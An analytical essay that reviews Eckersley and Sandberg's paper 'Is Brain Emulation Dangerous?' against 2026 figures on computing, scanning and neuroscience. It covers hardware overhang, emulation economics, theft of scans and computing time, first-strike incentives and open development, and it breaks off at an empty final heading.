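# "Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?": Eckersley and Sandberg's paper and how its assumptions look in 2026

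## What brain emulation is and what the paper asks

Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical way of running a human mind on a computer. Engineers would scan a person's brain in fine detail, build a software model that reproduces its functions, and run it. If this worked, the copy (called an emulation, or an "upload" in older writing) would have that person's memories and skills and respond much as that person would. Nobody has done this with a human brain, and in 2026 the technology remains almost entirely theoretical.

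Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg treated brain emulation as a possible source of catastrophe in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, which they submitted to the Journal of Artificial General Intelligence in July 2013. It came out in April 2014, in a volume dated 2013. Eckersley was a computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist by training, worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. By then Sandberg had worked for years on the engineering side of brain emulation, and the economist Robin Hanson had studied for nearly two decades how emulated workers would affect an economy.

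### What it would take

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, names four conditions that must all hold before anyone can run a human emulation:

1. Computers exist that can simulate a brain at high enough resolution.
2. Some project has the budget to buy that much computing power.
3. A scanner can record at least one human brain at that resolution.
4. Neuroscientists know enough to turn the scan into a model that runs.

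Sandberg estimated when emulation might arrive using a Monte Carlo model, which draws uncertain quantities at random many times and tallies the results. For each of 100,000 scenarios, he drew a level of detail, which fixes the computing requirement C; a budget B between a million and a billion dollars; and a future path M(t) for the computing power that a dollar buys. The hardware is ready in the first year when M(t) × B reaches C. The model also draws random completion dates for scanning and neuroscience, and emulation arrives on the latest of the three dates. In half of the scenarios where emulation arrives at all, it does so before 2064. Sandberg advised taking such predictions "with a great deal of salt", because the inputs are largely his own guesses.

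The size of C depends on how much of the brain's machinery the software has to represent, which nobody knows. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop the year before, lists eleven levels of detail, from crude functional modules down to quantum interactions between molecules. Most of the workshop's participants expected the required level to be between 4 and 6. Level 4 is a network of neurons that fire, level 5 adds the electrical state of each cell's membrane, and level 6 adds the concentrations of the chemicals inside. The processing load rises from about 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second at level 4 to about 10<sup>25</sup> at level 6, a factor of ten million. The scanner would need to resolve details of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, since the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across.

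### Knowing the parts without knowing the whole

Sandberg and Bostrom hold that engineers could emulate a brain without first understanding how it produces thought, and the rest of their roadmap depends on this claim. In their view, a builder needs a database of the brain's components and connections, plus "the local update rules that change brain states from moment to moment". Even with an emulation running, builders might still not know why a given patch of cortex is organised as it is. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compares the job to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer who knows the language can do without understanding the program.

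The word "emulation" comes from computing, and Sandberg and Bostrom give it a precise sense. Suppose a system has a state x that changes by a rule f under inputs I, and produces outputs by a rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system simulates the original if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives nearly the same outputs. It emulates the original if it also runs on the same rule f, though its states may be labelled differently. A lookup table of somebody's usual replies might pass as a poor simulation of that person, but it could never be an emulation. Brains are probably chaotic, so no copy would track its original exactly for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, under which the model's errors only have to be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the copy behaves in a way the original might have.

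The update rules have to cover learning as well as signalling. Without plasticity rules, which govern how connections between neurons change, an emulation could not form a lasting memory or learn a new job. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a more recent essay, divides the problem along this line into scanning and "functionalization", and points out that either is useless without the other. The roundworm *C. elegans* shows the gap between the two. Biologists published its connectome, the full wiring of its 302 neurons, in 1986, but Sandberg and Bostrom noted in 2008 that biologists still lacked detailed electrical measurements of the cells.

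The roadmap sets out limits to this premise. Builders need some understanding of brain function to know which data matter and to check whether a model works. Emulation also requires what physicists call scale separation, meaning that below some level of detail, finer events don't affect the larger behaviour. Lasers have this property, so a physicist can predict the beam without following every atom, but turbulent fluids lack it. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains also lack it.

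Other critics doubt that an emulation would have experiences at all. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, reports the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum's argument that consciousness may depend on the brain's particular mix of electrical and chemical coding, in which case a model of neurons and their connections would miss it. This matters a great deal for how people ought to treat emulations, but much less for whether emulations could upset an economy or a balance of power, since they could do that just by acting like the people they came from.

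### A worker who is also a file

An emulation that did act like its original could do that person's desk work and, with a robot body, some of their physical work. Unlike a human employee's mind, its mind is data, and Hanson assumes that a computer can read its current state and write it to other hardware. An operator could then back up the emulation, send it over a network, pause and resume it, or load it into a second machine while the first kept running. The two running copies would start with identical memories and skills, without either needing twenty years of upbringing and schooling, and would begin to diverge at once.

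The computing power needed to run many emulations at a human pace could also run a few much faster. Sandberg says the maximum speed depends on how far the brain's work can be split across parallel processors. Altering emulations is more speculative. Sloat, in *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One*, quotes the researcher Carl Shulman on changing the software to mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. Shulman expected most such experiments to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make it more productive. A few successes would be enough, because an operator could keep the improved version and run as many copies as the hardware allowed.

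### Wages and growth

Hanson uses the example of an emulated contract lawyer to work out the effect on wages. Suppose somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She will plausibly agree if the copy could earn enough to have a life worth living, and if wages are high she may agree even when the copy must start life owing the price of its own hardware. The same reasoning applies to each further copy. Every copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers the wage, so copying stops only when pay reaches the lowest level she will accept. This could happen even if most emulations refused such offers, because a few willing ones can fill the market, and a large share of all contract lawyers could end up as copies of one woman.

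Hanson later put the resting point of wages into words for Gizmodo, and they translate directly into a formula:

wage = h + T/n + p

Here h is the cost of renting and running the hardware for one emulation, T is the cost of training an emulation for the job, n is the number of trained copies that share that cost, and p is whatever extra it takes to make two good candidates compete. If training costs $1 million, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each copy when a thousand copies share it, and $1 when a million do. The remaining cost is mostly h, which falls as computers get cheaper and can fall below the cost of a person's food and rent.

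The decline would take time. Hanson grants that early emulations would lack good bodies, that a crowd of near-identical minds might do badly at creative work, and that any labour market needs time to absorb newcomers. He also allows that copies of the same mind might agree to limit their numbers to keep their price up, as a cartel does. In Sandberg's model, emulations become competitive with human workers once they cost roughly a million dollars each.

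Copyable labour would also change how fast an economy can grow. Hanson's *Brain emulation economies* (2015) starts from the observation that factories can make machines quickly but nobody can produce skilled workers quickly, so each additional machine has fewer people to run it and adds less output. In a textbook production function, output is K<sup>1/3</sup>L<sup>2/3</sup>, where K is capital and L is labour. Doubling only the machines raises output by about 26 percent, while doubling both machines and workers doubles it. If factories can make both, they can keep doubling output until land or raw materials run short. Hanson concludes that such an economy might double in a month or less, whereas the present one takes about fifteen years.

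In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* Hanson adds that a workforce made of computers would get cheaper at the rate computers do, and that heavier spending on computers would speed up their improvement. He also appeals to history. By his figures output doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every 900 years among farmers and every 15 years since industry took hold, so that growth sped up roughly 250-fold and then 60-fold. Another jump of that kind, he writes, would bring the doubling time to between a week and a month. (His own numbers give something nearer three weeks to three months.)

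Two past jumps are weak evidence for the size of a third. The argument from copyable labour is stronger, but it supports the direction of change better than its speed. How fast the economy doubles would depend on how fast factories can build computers and more factories, and Hanson does not derive that rate. The economist Bryan Caplan called monthly doubling the craziest claim in Hanson's later book on the subject. Caplan also asked, on Econlib (2016), why employers would copy a cross-section of humanity when they could copy its most docile workaholics. That is a good objection to Hanson's detailed picture of emulation society, which relies on how people typically behave. But it gives no reason to expect higher wages, since workers who ask for little would push wages even lower.

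Hanson expects most humans to stop working and live comfortably on investments, because the wealth of people who own land and machine-making businesses would grow about as fast as the economy. People who own nothing but their ability to work would have no investments to live on. Owners would stay comfortable only as long as they could keep their property, in a world where most thinking happens on computers that somebody might break into.

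### Laws made for one body per person

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) considered the interests of the emulations themselves. Much of the article is about animals, since researchers would emulate mice before people. Sandberg recommends treating an emulated animal like the real one unless there is evidence that it differs in the relevant way. With human emulations, the ethical questions also become questions about social order, because much of the law assumes that a person is in one place and cannot be copied.

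Sandberg discussed some of the legal questions that copying raises in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*. He asked whether a contract signed before copying binds both the original and the copy, whether both are married, whether both are responsible for a crime committed earlier, and whether each gets an equal share of the property, even if the copy is an inactive backup. Elections may be the hardest case. If copying is easy, a candidate with enough hardware could create voters. Denying copies the vote would prevent that, but it would disenfranchise what might soon be most of the population.

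Other problems come from the hardware. Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain* lists several that Sandberg's article discusses, including privacy, indefinite hibernation, and dealings between minds that think at vastly different speeds. According to Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he suggested in a 2013 talk that emulations might have a right to run in real time, since an emulation on a slow machine could not keep up with human society. In a passage that Chomanski quotes, Sandberg observes that anybody with access to the system could erase or change emulations, and that they could suffer "undetectable violations such as illicit copying". Hanson had described the same crime twenty years earlier, writing that an emulation who loses one copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies in forced labour.

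None of this amounts to a catastrophe by itself. Legislatures have rewritten property and family law before, but that took generations, and in Hanson's economy they might not even have years. But according to *Can software suffer?* (2014), the publisher's summary of Sandberg's article, he calls emulations potentially "a massively disruptive force" and considers whether they could add to the risk of human extinction.

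### Two papers in one issue

Eth, Foust and Whale's *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) appeared in the same journal issue as Eckersley and Sandberg's paper, with the same submission and publication dates. They asked whether anyone could plausibly develop emulation by 2063. Their list of technologies differs slightly from Sandberg's. It includes scanning the brain, translating the scan into a model, running the model, and simulating a body and surroundings for it, but has no separate entry for money. They were most uncertain about whether engineers could build tiny probes to gather data inside a living brain, and whether the culture around the technology would be cooperative or competitive. From these two uncertainties they drew four scenarios, and they thought the most likely was that emulation arrives and people put it to "moderately cooperative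 ends".

Eckersley and Sandberg assume only that emulation has some chance of appearing within a century, so they don't need such a forecast. A bad enough outcome can deserve precautions even if it is unlikely. They therefore ask whether emulation has features, predictable before anyone builds it, that could make it catastrophically dangerous, and which policies, if any, could make it safer. Copying and adjustable speed are obvious candidates for such features, because an emulated mind would be software, whoever's brain it came from.

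## Whether earlier emulation would be safer

Copying an emulation and speeding it up both take computing power, so the potential harm from either depends on how much computing power is available when the first emulation works. Eckersley and Sandberg therefore think emulation is probably safer if it comes sooner, "because slower CPUs would make the technology's impact more gradual". They also suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. They say this depends more on the scenario.

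### The case for arriving early and for scanning early

The argument for early arrival is that slow computers would limit how many emulations could run at first. Suppose a laboratory has a scan and a working model, but running one emulation takes a billion dollars' worth of hardware. Hardly anybody would lose a job over it. As chips improved, a few more emulations could run each year, and governments could watch the numbers grow. If the same breakthrough came decades later, when the hardware cost a hundred dollars, the laboratory could run millions of copies almost at once. Computing power beyond what the first emulation needs is called a hardware overhang, and it grows with delay. If a dollar buys twice as much computing every d years, delaying the breakthrough by Δ years makes the overhang 2<sup>Δ/d</sup> times as large. With a doubling time of two years, a twenty-year delay multiplies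 it by about a thousand.

This implies funding scanning and neuroscience now, so that both are ready before the computers are. Slower chip development would also shrink the overhang, but nobody is likely to restrain the chip industry for the sake of brain emulation. Emulation research is much easier to influence. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it.

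However, developing emulation sooner would leave less time to adapt before it arrives, and Sandberg thinks adapting could take a global effort lasting decades.

The case for early scanning is harder to reconstruct, because "initial population" could mean running copies or different people. Slow computers are supposed to prevent a sudden large population of running copies, so the phrase makes more sense if it means different people. If neuroscientists finish their work first and a laboratory then scans one volunteer, every emulation in the world will for a while be a copy of that volunteer, and the laboratory will control all of them. If scans of a thousand people are already in storage when the model starts working, the first emulations can have a thousand different characters and sets of loyalties, and perhaps many different owners. On this reading, governments should fund scanners ahead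 of neuroscience, scan many kinds of people, and divide control of the scans among many groups.

### Which technology comes last

Sandberg's Monte Carlo model is a useful test of both arguments because it shows which of the required technologies arrives last in each scenario. The price of computing follows an S-shaped curve, which Sandberg fitted to many random resamplings of historical data, so each scenario has its own growth path and ceiling. Serious work on scanning starts at some point within 30 years and then takes about ten years, with a standard deviation of ten. Work on neuroscience starts on the same date, but Sandberg gave its duration a standard deviation of 30 years because nobody will know which past projects it resembles until much of the work is done.

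Half of the projected arrival dates for brain emulation fall between 2053 and 2080, with a median of 2064. Hardware is the last prerequisite to be ready in 56 percent of the projections, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent.

Sandberg measures the overhang as the number of emulations that a million dollars' worth of computing can run on the day emulation arrives. When hardware comes last, that number is between one thousandth and one, because the project can only just afford a single emulation and may have spent a billion dollars on it. When scanning or neuroscience comes last, the number has no upper limit. The densest half of the results stays below a thousand, but the top quarter reaches several billion and the top tenth reaches 10<sup>16</sup>, which is over a million emulations for every person alive. Sandberg is unsure how seriously to take these extremes, which require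 the brain to be surprisingly simple and the breakthrough to come long after chips have become cheap enough.

Energy needs widen the gap. In most scenarios, an emulation needs far more power than a living brain, and in some it needs more than the world's electricity output. Power would therefore limit the number of emulations even if chips were plentiful. In the late scenarios where neuroscience was the holdup, computers have become so efficient that power no longer limits the number either.

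These results support Eckersley and Sandberg's worry about fast computers, but they don't show that an early date is safe. Emulation tends to arrive earlier in scenarios where scanning or neuroscience comes last than in those where hardware does, partly because Sandberg assumed that research starts within 30 years. So many of the early arrivals in his model have no cap on the overhang. "Sooner is safer" holds if computer prices follow a fixed path and only the date of the breakthrough changes. It fails as a rule for comparing different possible futures, because the order in which the technologies arrive is a better guide to safety than the year.

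### Hanson's objection to the floor on computing costs

The S-shaped curve means that computing eventually stops getting cheaper. Hanson objected to this when he read an earlier version of the model. He could imagine costs falling more slowly, but not levelling off for good while artificial computing was still much more expensive than biological brains, which evolution has hardly perfected. He also pointed out that a fixed budget implies an economy that never grows.

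In an appendix to version 1.2, Sandberg removes the floor and fits a plain exponential instead. He concedes that the assumption of a minimum economic cost is "not obviously true", since a rich enough civilisation could afford vast resources. His results with different data and curves follow.

| Computing costs in the model | A quarter, half and three quarters arrive by | Hardware never suffices | Last to arrive |
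|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, 2006 data | 2053, 2064, 2080 | 20% | hardware 56%, neuroscience 35%, scanning 8% |
| S-curve, 2001 data | 2047, 2059, 2074 | 51% | neuroscience 51%, hardware 32%, scanning 17% |
| Exponential | 2101, 2115, 2129 | never happens | usually hardware |

Removing the floor makes emulation certain to become affordable, but it delays the median date by half a century because a single exponential follows the slow long-run trend in computing and misses the faster growth after 2000. The overhangs are mild because hardware is nearly always the last requirement to be met. This is the clearest evidence that lateness alone isn't the danger, since emulation arrives far later in these scenarios than in the main ones, but less abruptly.

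The appendix does not address Hanson's complaint about budgets. A project with a larger budget, say thirty billion dollars, could run its first emulation when a million dollars would still buy only one thirty-thousandth of one. The world would then have a long time to get used to emulations before they became cheap enough to compete for anyone's job.

### Full scanners and empty models

The two arguments about timing conflict when neuroscience comes last. Laboratories may have been scanning people for years by then, producing the large and varied collection of scanned brains that early scanning is meant to provide. But Sandberg expects the least warning in these scenarios, because the breakthrough may come after a long stretch without visible progress, when most outsiders have stopped paying attention. If hardware comes last, working emulations of small animals would give years of warning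 before human emulation. A government that funded scanners and left neuroscience for later would help create the overhang that early emulation is meant to avoid.

Developing scanning first, then neuroscience, then hardware would satisfy both arguments. But early scanning would help less than it seems to. While hardware is scarce, the first project can run only one or a few emulations, and the other scans stay in storage. More varied emulations would come later, and only if the people paying for hardware wanted them. An employer would be more likely to copy the most profitable scan repeatedly. A collection of scans protects against a population of clones only if its owners have their own computers, or if the law requires operators to use scans of many people.

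Eckersley and Sandberg were right to hold this view less firmly. A large overhang can multiply the number of emulations by billions, while the benefit of a varied collection depends on what its owners later do with it.

### What an emulation would need in 2026

Nobody has narrowed down the level of detail an emulation needs much since 2008. Zanichelli and colleagues still quote a range of 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> operations per second for a human brain, but hardware has improved enormously and now reaches the bottom of that range. They also calculate the requirements of two sample models. One treats each neuron as a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. The other divides each neuron into five electrical compartments and has synapses that briefly weaken or strengthen with use. Simulating a human brain with either model would take a large cluster of chips,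 but AI companies have already built clusters big enough.

Schons estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that simulating a human brain with very simple neurons would take one to three petabytes of memory and about 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second, or about 20,000 graphics chips. The closest attempt so far is a 2024 simulation at Fudan University in China, which ran 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 chips at roughly a hundredth of natural speed. The researchers guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one of their own team.

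At about $2 an hour to rent an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, 20,000 of them would cost $40,000 an hour. Speed is also limited, because these models update every neuron each tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and the chips must exchange signals before the next step. With 4.3 million neurons on each chip, the neuron calculations alone take roughly 11 microseconds. A copy running at five times human speed has 20 microseconds for each step, which leaves some time for communication, but at ten times it has only 10, too few even for the calculations. At five times human speed, an emulated lawyer does five hours of work in one, so each hour of work would cost at least about $8,000.

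Buying 20,000 chips at around $30,000 each would cost $600 million, which is under Sandberg's billion-dollar ceiling for a project. By his test, the hardware for a fairly crude emulation is already available, but the scanner and the neuroscience are not. If a crude model is good enough, hardware can no longer be the last of the three to arrive, and each further year of chip production adds to the overhang.

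As a rough illustration, suppose the world has the equivalent of 40 million H100s at the end of 2026. If someone worked out how to build an emulation then, all those chips together could run 2,000 of them. If the stock doubled every year and the discovery came ten years later, there would be the equivalent of about 41 billion H100s, enough for two million emulations. Other users would want most of those chips, but 1 percent of them could run about 20,000 emulations. Even two million would be a tiny part of the world's workforce, but they could all be copies of the best chip designers alive.

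The answer also depends heavily on how much detail an emulation needs. If it has to include the chemistry inside each cell, at about 10<sup>25</sup> operations per second, it needs a million times as much computing as Schons's estimate. After ten years of doubling, the world's computers could then run only two emulations. Neuroscientists don't yet know how much detail is necessary, so anybody who is confident that an early breakthrough would be gradual, or that a late one would be explosive, is making an assumption about the brain.

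Overhang may also increase the number of copies faster than it increases their speed. By Zanichelli and colleagues' figures, every two years the peak arithmetic speed of computer hardware has tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and the bandwidth between chips only 1.4-fold. Over ten years that compounds to about 240-fold, 10-fold and 5-fold. Emulations depend heavily on moving data, so a late breakthrough looks more likely to produce many emulations running at roughly human speed than a few running thousands of times faster. Better software could ease this limit. Updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it would cut the arithmetic by a couple of orders of magnitude and reduce the traffic between chips, so even the hardware that ran the first emulation might soon do more than it did at first.

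### The missing rules for learning

Both sample models from Zanichelli and colleagues leave out the plasticity rules for changes that last hours or days. An emulation built this way might talk like the original person for a short while, but it would form no lasting memory of the conversation.

Neuroscientists have candidate rules for how synapses change. The best known strengthens a synapse when the sending neuron fires tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens it when the order is reversed. Simple versions predict the wrong changes when neurons fire in bursts or at different rates. To find a better rule, researchers would need to follow the same synapses in a living brain for days, but the methods detailed enough to trace a brain's full wiring work only on dead tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that researchers still largely cannot track these changes reliably.

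The economic upheaval could not happen until these plasticity rules were understood, which makes them a strong candidate for the last piece to arrive, with a growing overhang in the meantime. This is somewhat reassuring, because a human emulation that could talk but not learn would be a very public warning, which Sandberg's scenarios for late neuroscience otherwise lack. The final step might still be abrupt, because if human brains share most of their plasticity rules, one discovery could turn every stored scan into a trainable worker.

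The gap also weakens the case for early scanning, since people who don't know what an emulation needs can't be sure of recording it. Scanning destroys the brain, so any details they miss can't be recorded later. Electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse but little of its chemistry. Newer methods that swell and stain the tissue can label about twenty proteins, but Schons warns that a model might need hundreds of molecular labels.

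Until neuroscientists know which details of a brain scan matter, nobody can safely discard any of them. The raw images of one human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, about a million times the memory that Schons expects a running simulation to need. Storing a thousand such scans in the meantime would be a huge project.

### Many copies of a few people

Scanning one person would be a huge project too. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that, at present speeds, 30,000 electron microscopes would need a decade to image one human brain. Imaging swollen tissue with light microscopes might cost much less. One such method imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain in 6.5 hours. At that speed, one microscope would need about 890,000 years to image a human brain. A different light microscope collects data 56 times as fast, but not sharply enough to trace the wiring. If engineers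 could combine that speed with the sharper method, 16,000 microscopes could finish in a year. At $175,000 to $250,000 each, they would cost about $3 billion to $4 billion, not counting staff, chemicals, storage or any repeat passes to stain more proteins.

Schons's figures are much higher. Extrapolating from the mouse at current equipment prices, Schons estimates that the first human wiring diagram would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions. Prices could fall a long way. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has already dropped from about $16,500 for the first roundworm to about $100 in recent work on small animals. The cost per neuron would have to reach one cent for a human brain to cost a billion dollars.

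At $10 billion a scan, scanning a thousand people would cost $10 trillion. Running another copy of someone already scanned would require only more chips. Sandberg foresaw that a few brains might serve as templates for many emulations if scanning were the last technology to arrive. Expensive scans would have the same effect whichever technology came last. The two million emulations in the illustration might be copies of ten people, with only ten sets of habits and blind spots among them. Choosing the ten carefully would help, but someone would have to be trusted to choose them.

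Scanning therefore has to be cheap as well as early to give the first population much variety. At the moment these aims conflict, because waiting for cheaper scans allows more chips to accumulate. Schons also expects the first emulations to be generic composites, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains to get enough. Early scanning would still help them build such a model, but the whole initial population might then be copies of a single composite mind that never belonged to a real person.

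## Whether the computers could be kept secure

Eckersley and Sandberg think the danger of emulation depends heavily on whether owners can prevent the theft of brain scans and the computers that run them. Someone who owns a scan of a gifted engineer and the chips to run it, for example, profits only as long as nobody steals either. The paper measures computing time in CPU cycles, the ticks of a processor's clock. In its view, emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in CPU cycles, but is more likely to destabilise relations between states if cycles are "ultimately easy to steal".

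### What a thief would gain

Criminals already steal computing time, for example by breaking into a company's cloud account and mining cryptocurrency until somebody notices the bill. They earn only what the coins sell for, which limits how much effort the crime is worth. A machine that can run an emulation could do almost any desk job, so the same break-in would earn them much more.

Eckersley and Sandberg's worry was plausibly that a thief could hijack a data centre, delete the emulations running there and load others that would work for the thief. The hardware would survive intact, but everybody who lived on it would be dead unless they had a backup elsewhere. In Hanson's wage formula, hardware and training make up most of the cost of an emulation. The thief would pay for neither, and so could undercut every honest employer.

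The thief could also copy the emulations. The originals would keep running, so their owner might never notice. Each copy would wake up captive, remembering being free. If a threat or a bribe failed, the thief could restore the copy to an earlier state and try something else, and the copy wouldn't remember the previous attempts.

Chomanski compares an emulation to a person with a hidden implant that lets somebody else change their personality or kill them by remote control. In Chomanski's view, whether it is acceptable to create such a person depends on whether the people with that control are likely to abuse it, and therefore on the institutions that restrain them. Chomanski presumes that few people would have such control over an emulation. But if the computer running it is insecure, anyone who can break in has that control, including people whom no institution restrains.

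A stolen emulation of a security expert would be especially dangerous, because its copies could break into more computers and use them to run more copies. Suppose that each month the copies capture enough hardware to increase their number by a fraction s, while defenders shut down a fraction d of them. After a month, N copies become N(1 + s − d). If s is 30 percent and d is 10 percent, the number grows about ninefold in a year. If the two figures are swapped, it falls to about 7 percent of its starting value. Growth would slow once the easy targets ran out, but a modest shift in the balance between attack and defence could still determine whether this kind of crime spreads or dies out.

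### How much a thief would have to take

Early emulations would be hard for a thief to run. Running even a crude one for a month on the 20,000 chips of Schons's estimate would use $29 million of somebody else's computing and draw about 14 megawatts for the chips alone, so the owner would probably notice. The thief also couldn't spread the work over thousands of hijacked home computers. The chips must exchange signals after every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and a round trip across the internet might take 20 milliseconds, so the emulation would run at least 200 times slower than a person.

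The file is also one to three petabytes, so sending it over a connection of 10 gigabits per second would take between nine days and four weeks, or longer if the owner limited outgoing traffic. An employee could instead carry it out of the building on 34 to 100 large hard drives. While a scan costs billions of dollars, the incentive to steal one would be enormous. But the thief would still need 20,000 chips to run the copy, so the likely culprits at this stage are governments and very large companies.

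These obstacles shrink as computing improves. If chips double in power every two years, a job that takes 20,000 of them today will take about 20 in 20 years, few enough to hide in almost any data centre. This supports Eckersley and Sandberg's preference for early emulation, independently of their worry about a hardware overhang.

### Striking first

Suppose two rival states each have enough hardware to run 100 emulated weapons designers. If one state destroys half of the other's hardware with missiles, it leads 100 to 50. If it captures that half in a cyberattack instead, it leads 150 to 50 and can use the captured machines to prepare its next attack. Each state therefore has a reason to attack first, even if neither wants a war.

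Defensive work could make this worse. A government that runs a thousand copies of its best security expert to look for flaws in its own computers will also learn how to break into any rival that uses the same software. The rival can't tell whether the copies are meant for defense or attack. It would also have less time to find out, since emulations running at five times human speed could do ten days of planning in a weekend. The Observer Research Foundation (2026), an Indian think tank, warns that emulated decision-makers in armed forces and governments would shorten decision cycles, make it harder to establish who was responsible for an action, and raise the risk of escalation.

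An arms race could start before anyone has a working emulation. A state that expects the winner to seize everyone else's computers will hurry, and developers in a hurry tend to neglect security. The size of the winner's lead also depends on which technology arrives last. If hardware does, the winner gains only a small initial advantage, but if neuroscience does, the winner may be running many emulations before its rivals know it has succeeded.

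Eckersley and Sandberg explore an extreme case they call "The Attacker Always Wins", which was described as "intriguing and disturbing" in a forum thread from soon after publication, *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*. Taken literally, the name implies that no owner can keep control of a networked computer against a determined intruder. Anyone who captured a data centre would then lose it to the next attacker. Two outcomes seem possible. Computers might keep changing hands, in which case few people would invest in hardware they expected to lose. Or one attacker might use a temporary lead to disarm all the others, by physical force if necessary, and rule everyone. Owners could protect their machines by disconnecting them and posting guards, but an emulation that can't use a network is much less useful as a worker.

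### When open code helps and when it hurts

Eckersley and Sandberg consider open development as a safeguard, which means publishing the methods and releasing the code as free or open-source software. They think this would make emulation safer if owners can keep their computers secure, but may make it more dangerous if insecurity is "deep and unavoidable".

The reversal probably happens because running an emulation takes software, a scan and hardware, and open development gives everybody the software. If the scans and hardware are secure, a thief can't do much with the software alone. Openness then lets more projects compete, so no single company or government controls all emulated labour. It also lets outsiders look for flaws, or for a hidden function that makes emulations obedient. States have less reason to raid each other's laboratories for methods that anyone can download. But if scans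 and hardware are easy to steal, a thief may lack only the software, which open development provides.

Secrecy would work less well in that second case, because a developer's own computers would be insecure too. Source code is also far smaller than a petabyte file, so a capable intelligence agency could probably steal it. Keeping the code secret would mainly stop weaker thieves, and only until somebody leaked it. Secrecy makes most sense if thousands of careless owners are losing chips and scans while one careful laboratory can still protect its code.

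Ordinary software offers evidence for both sides. The journalist Alexander Martin covered warnings from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre for The Record, a cybersecurity news site. His *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that attackers were combining cheap open AI models with hacking tools that developers originally made for testing defences. Both the models and the tools had legitimate uses. But openness also helps people repair software. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system whose code anyone can read, received fixes for more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month.

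Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively recommend open development because they see some arguments that computers can be secure. One argument that would support them is that an intruder can't break into a computer by force, but needs a flaw, and programmers can remove flaws. Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws, and an attacker has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding each one this year. The chance that the attacker finds none is 37 percent. If programmers remove all but ten, it rises to 99 percent. Removing most flaws therefore helps a lot even though an attacker needs only one, provided that programmers don't add new ones just as fast and that the flaws are in software, which owners can update.

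### The trouble with hardware

Flaws in a chip are much harder to fix, and Eckersley was pessimistic about them when he spoke with Luke Muehlhauser, a research analyst at the Open Philanthropy Project, in August 2015. Muehlhauser wanted to know which neglected security problems might take decades to solve and could matter once AI was much more capable. According to the published notes, *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley* (Open Philanthropy, 2015), researchers disagreed about whether anyone could build a truly secure system on existing hardware. Eckersley was among those who thought engineers would have to rebuild the hardware from the ground up.

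One problem is that computers leak information through side channels, such as how long a task takes, how much power it uses and what radio signals the machine emits. Designers accept some of these leaks in exchange for efficiency, and emulations might face the same trade-off. If a program saves computation by updating a synapse only when a signal arrives, its power use will rise and fall with the activity of the emulated brain, and an eavesdropper might learn something from the pattern.

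Computers also contain many smaller computers with designs from the 1980s and 1990s, which nobody has rigorously re-engineered to withstand modern attacks. Eckersley's example was the baseband chip, which runs low-level control programs in a mobile phone. These chips had well-documented bugs that let an attacker take over a phone remotely, and he knew of no credible plan to make secure ones. He wanted researchers to work out which hardware the most important AI systems would use and secure it in advance, because AI developers had more incentive to be first than to do security engineering.

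Eckersley also thought it was an open question whether uniform systems are more vulnerable than diverse ones. A uniform system can be very hard to break into if its makers have invested heavily in security, but an attack that succeeds on one copy works on every copy.

This question affects how people should store backups of emulations. Suppose each host has a 1 percent chance of a break-in every year. Somebody with copies on ten independent hosts will almost certainly not lose them all in a given year, but the chance that a thief gets at least one is nearly 10 percent. If all ten hosts use the same system, one flaw could let an attacker erase every copy. Chomanski favours competing institutions over a central authority, and argues that people are less vulnerable when several independent providers can give them what they need. That would protect emulations from an abusive host, but each additional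 host that keeps a copy increases the risk of theft.

Security guards who were all copies of the same person would also share the same weaknesses. In the 2015 conversation, Eckersley worried that attackers might use social engineering on AI security systems, fooling them as con artists fool human employees. Emulated guards would be vulnerable to the same tricks as those employees. A thief who stole one copy of a guard could rehearse a story on it thousands of times, resetting it after each failure, and then use the successful version against every other copy.

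The interview doesn't contradict the paper's tentative optimism, because rebuilding the hardware might remove much of the insecurity, even if it is deep. But the case for openness then depends on a huge engineering project that would take time. Early emulation would leave less time for that project and would run on chips much like those Eckersley distrusted, so the preference for early arrival is in tension with the hope for secure computers.

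### Attack and defence in 2026

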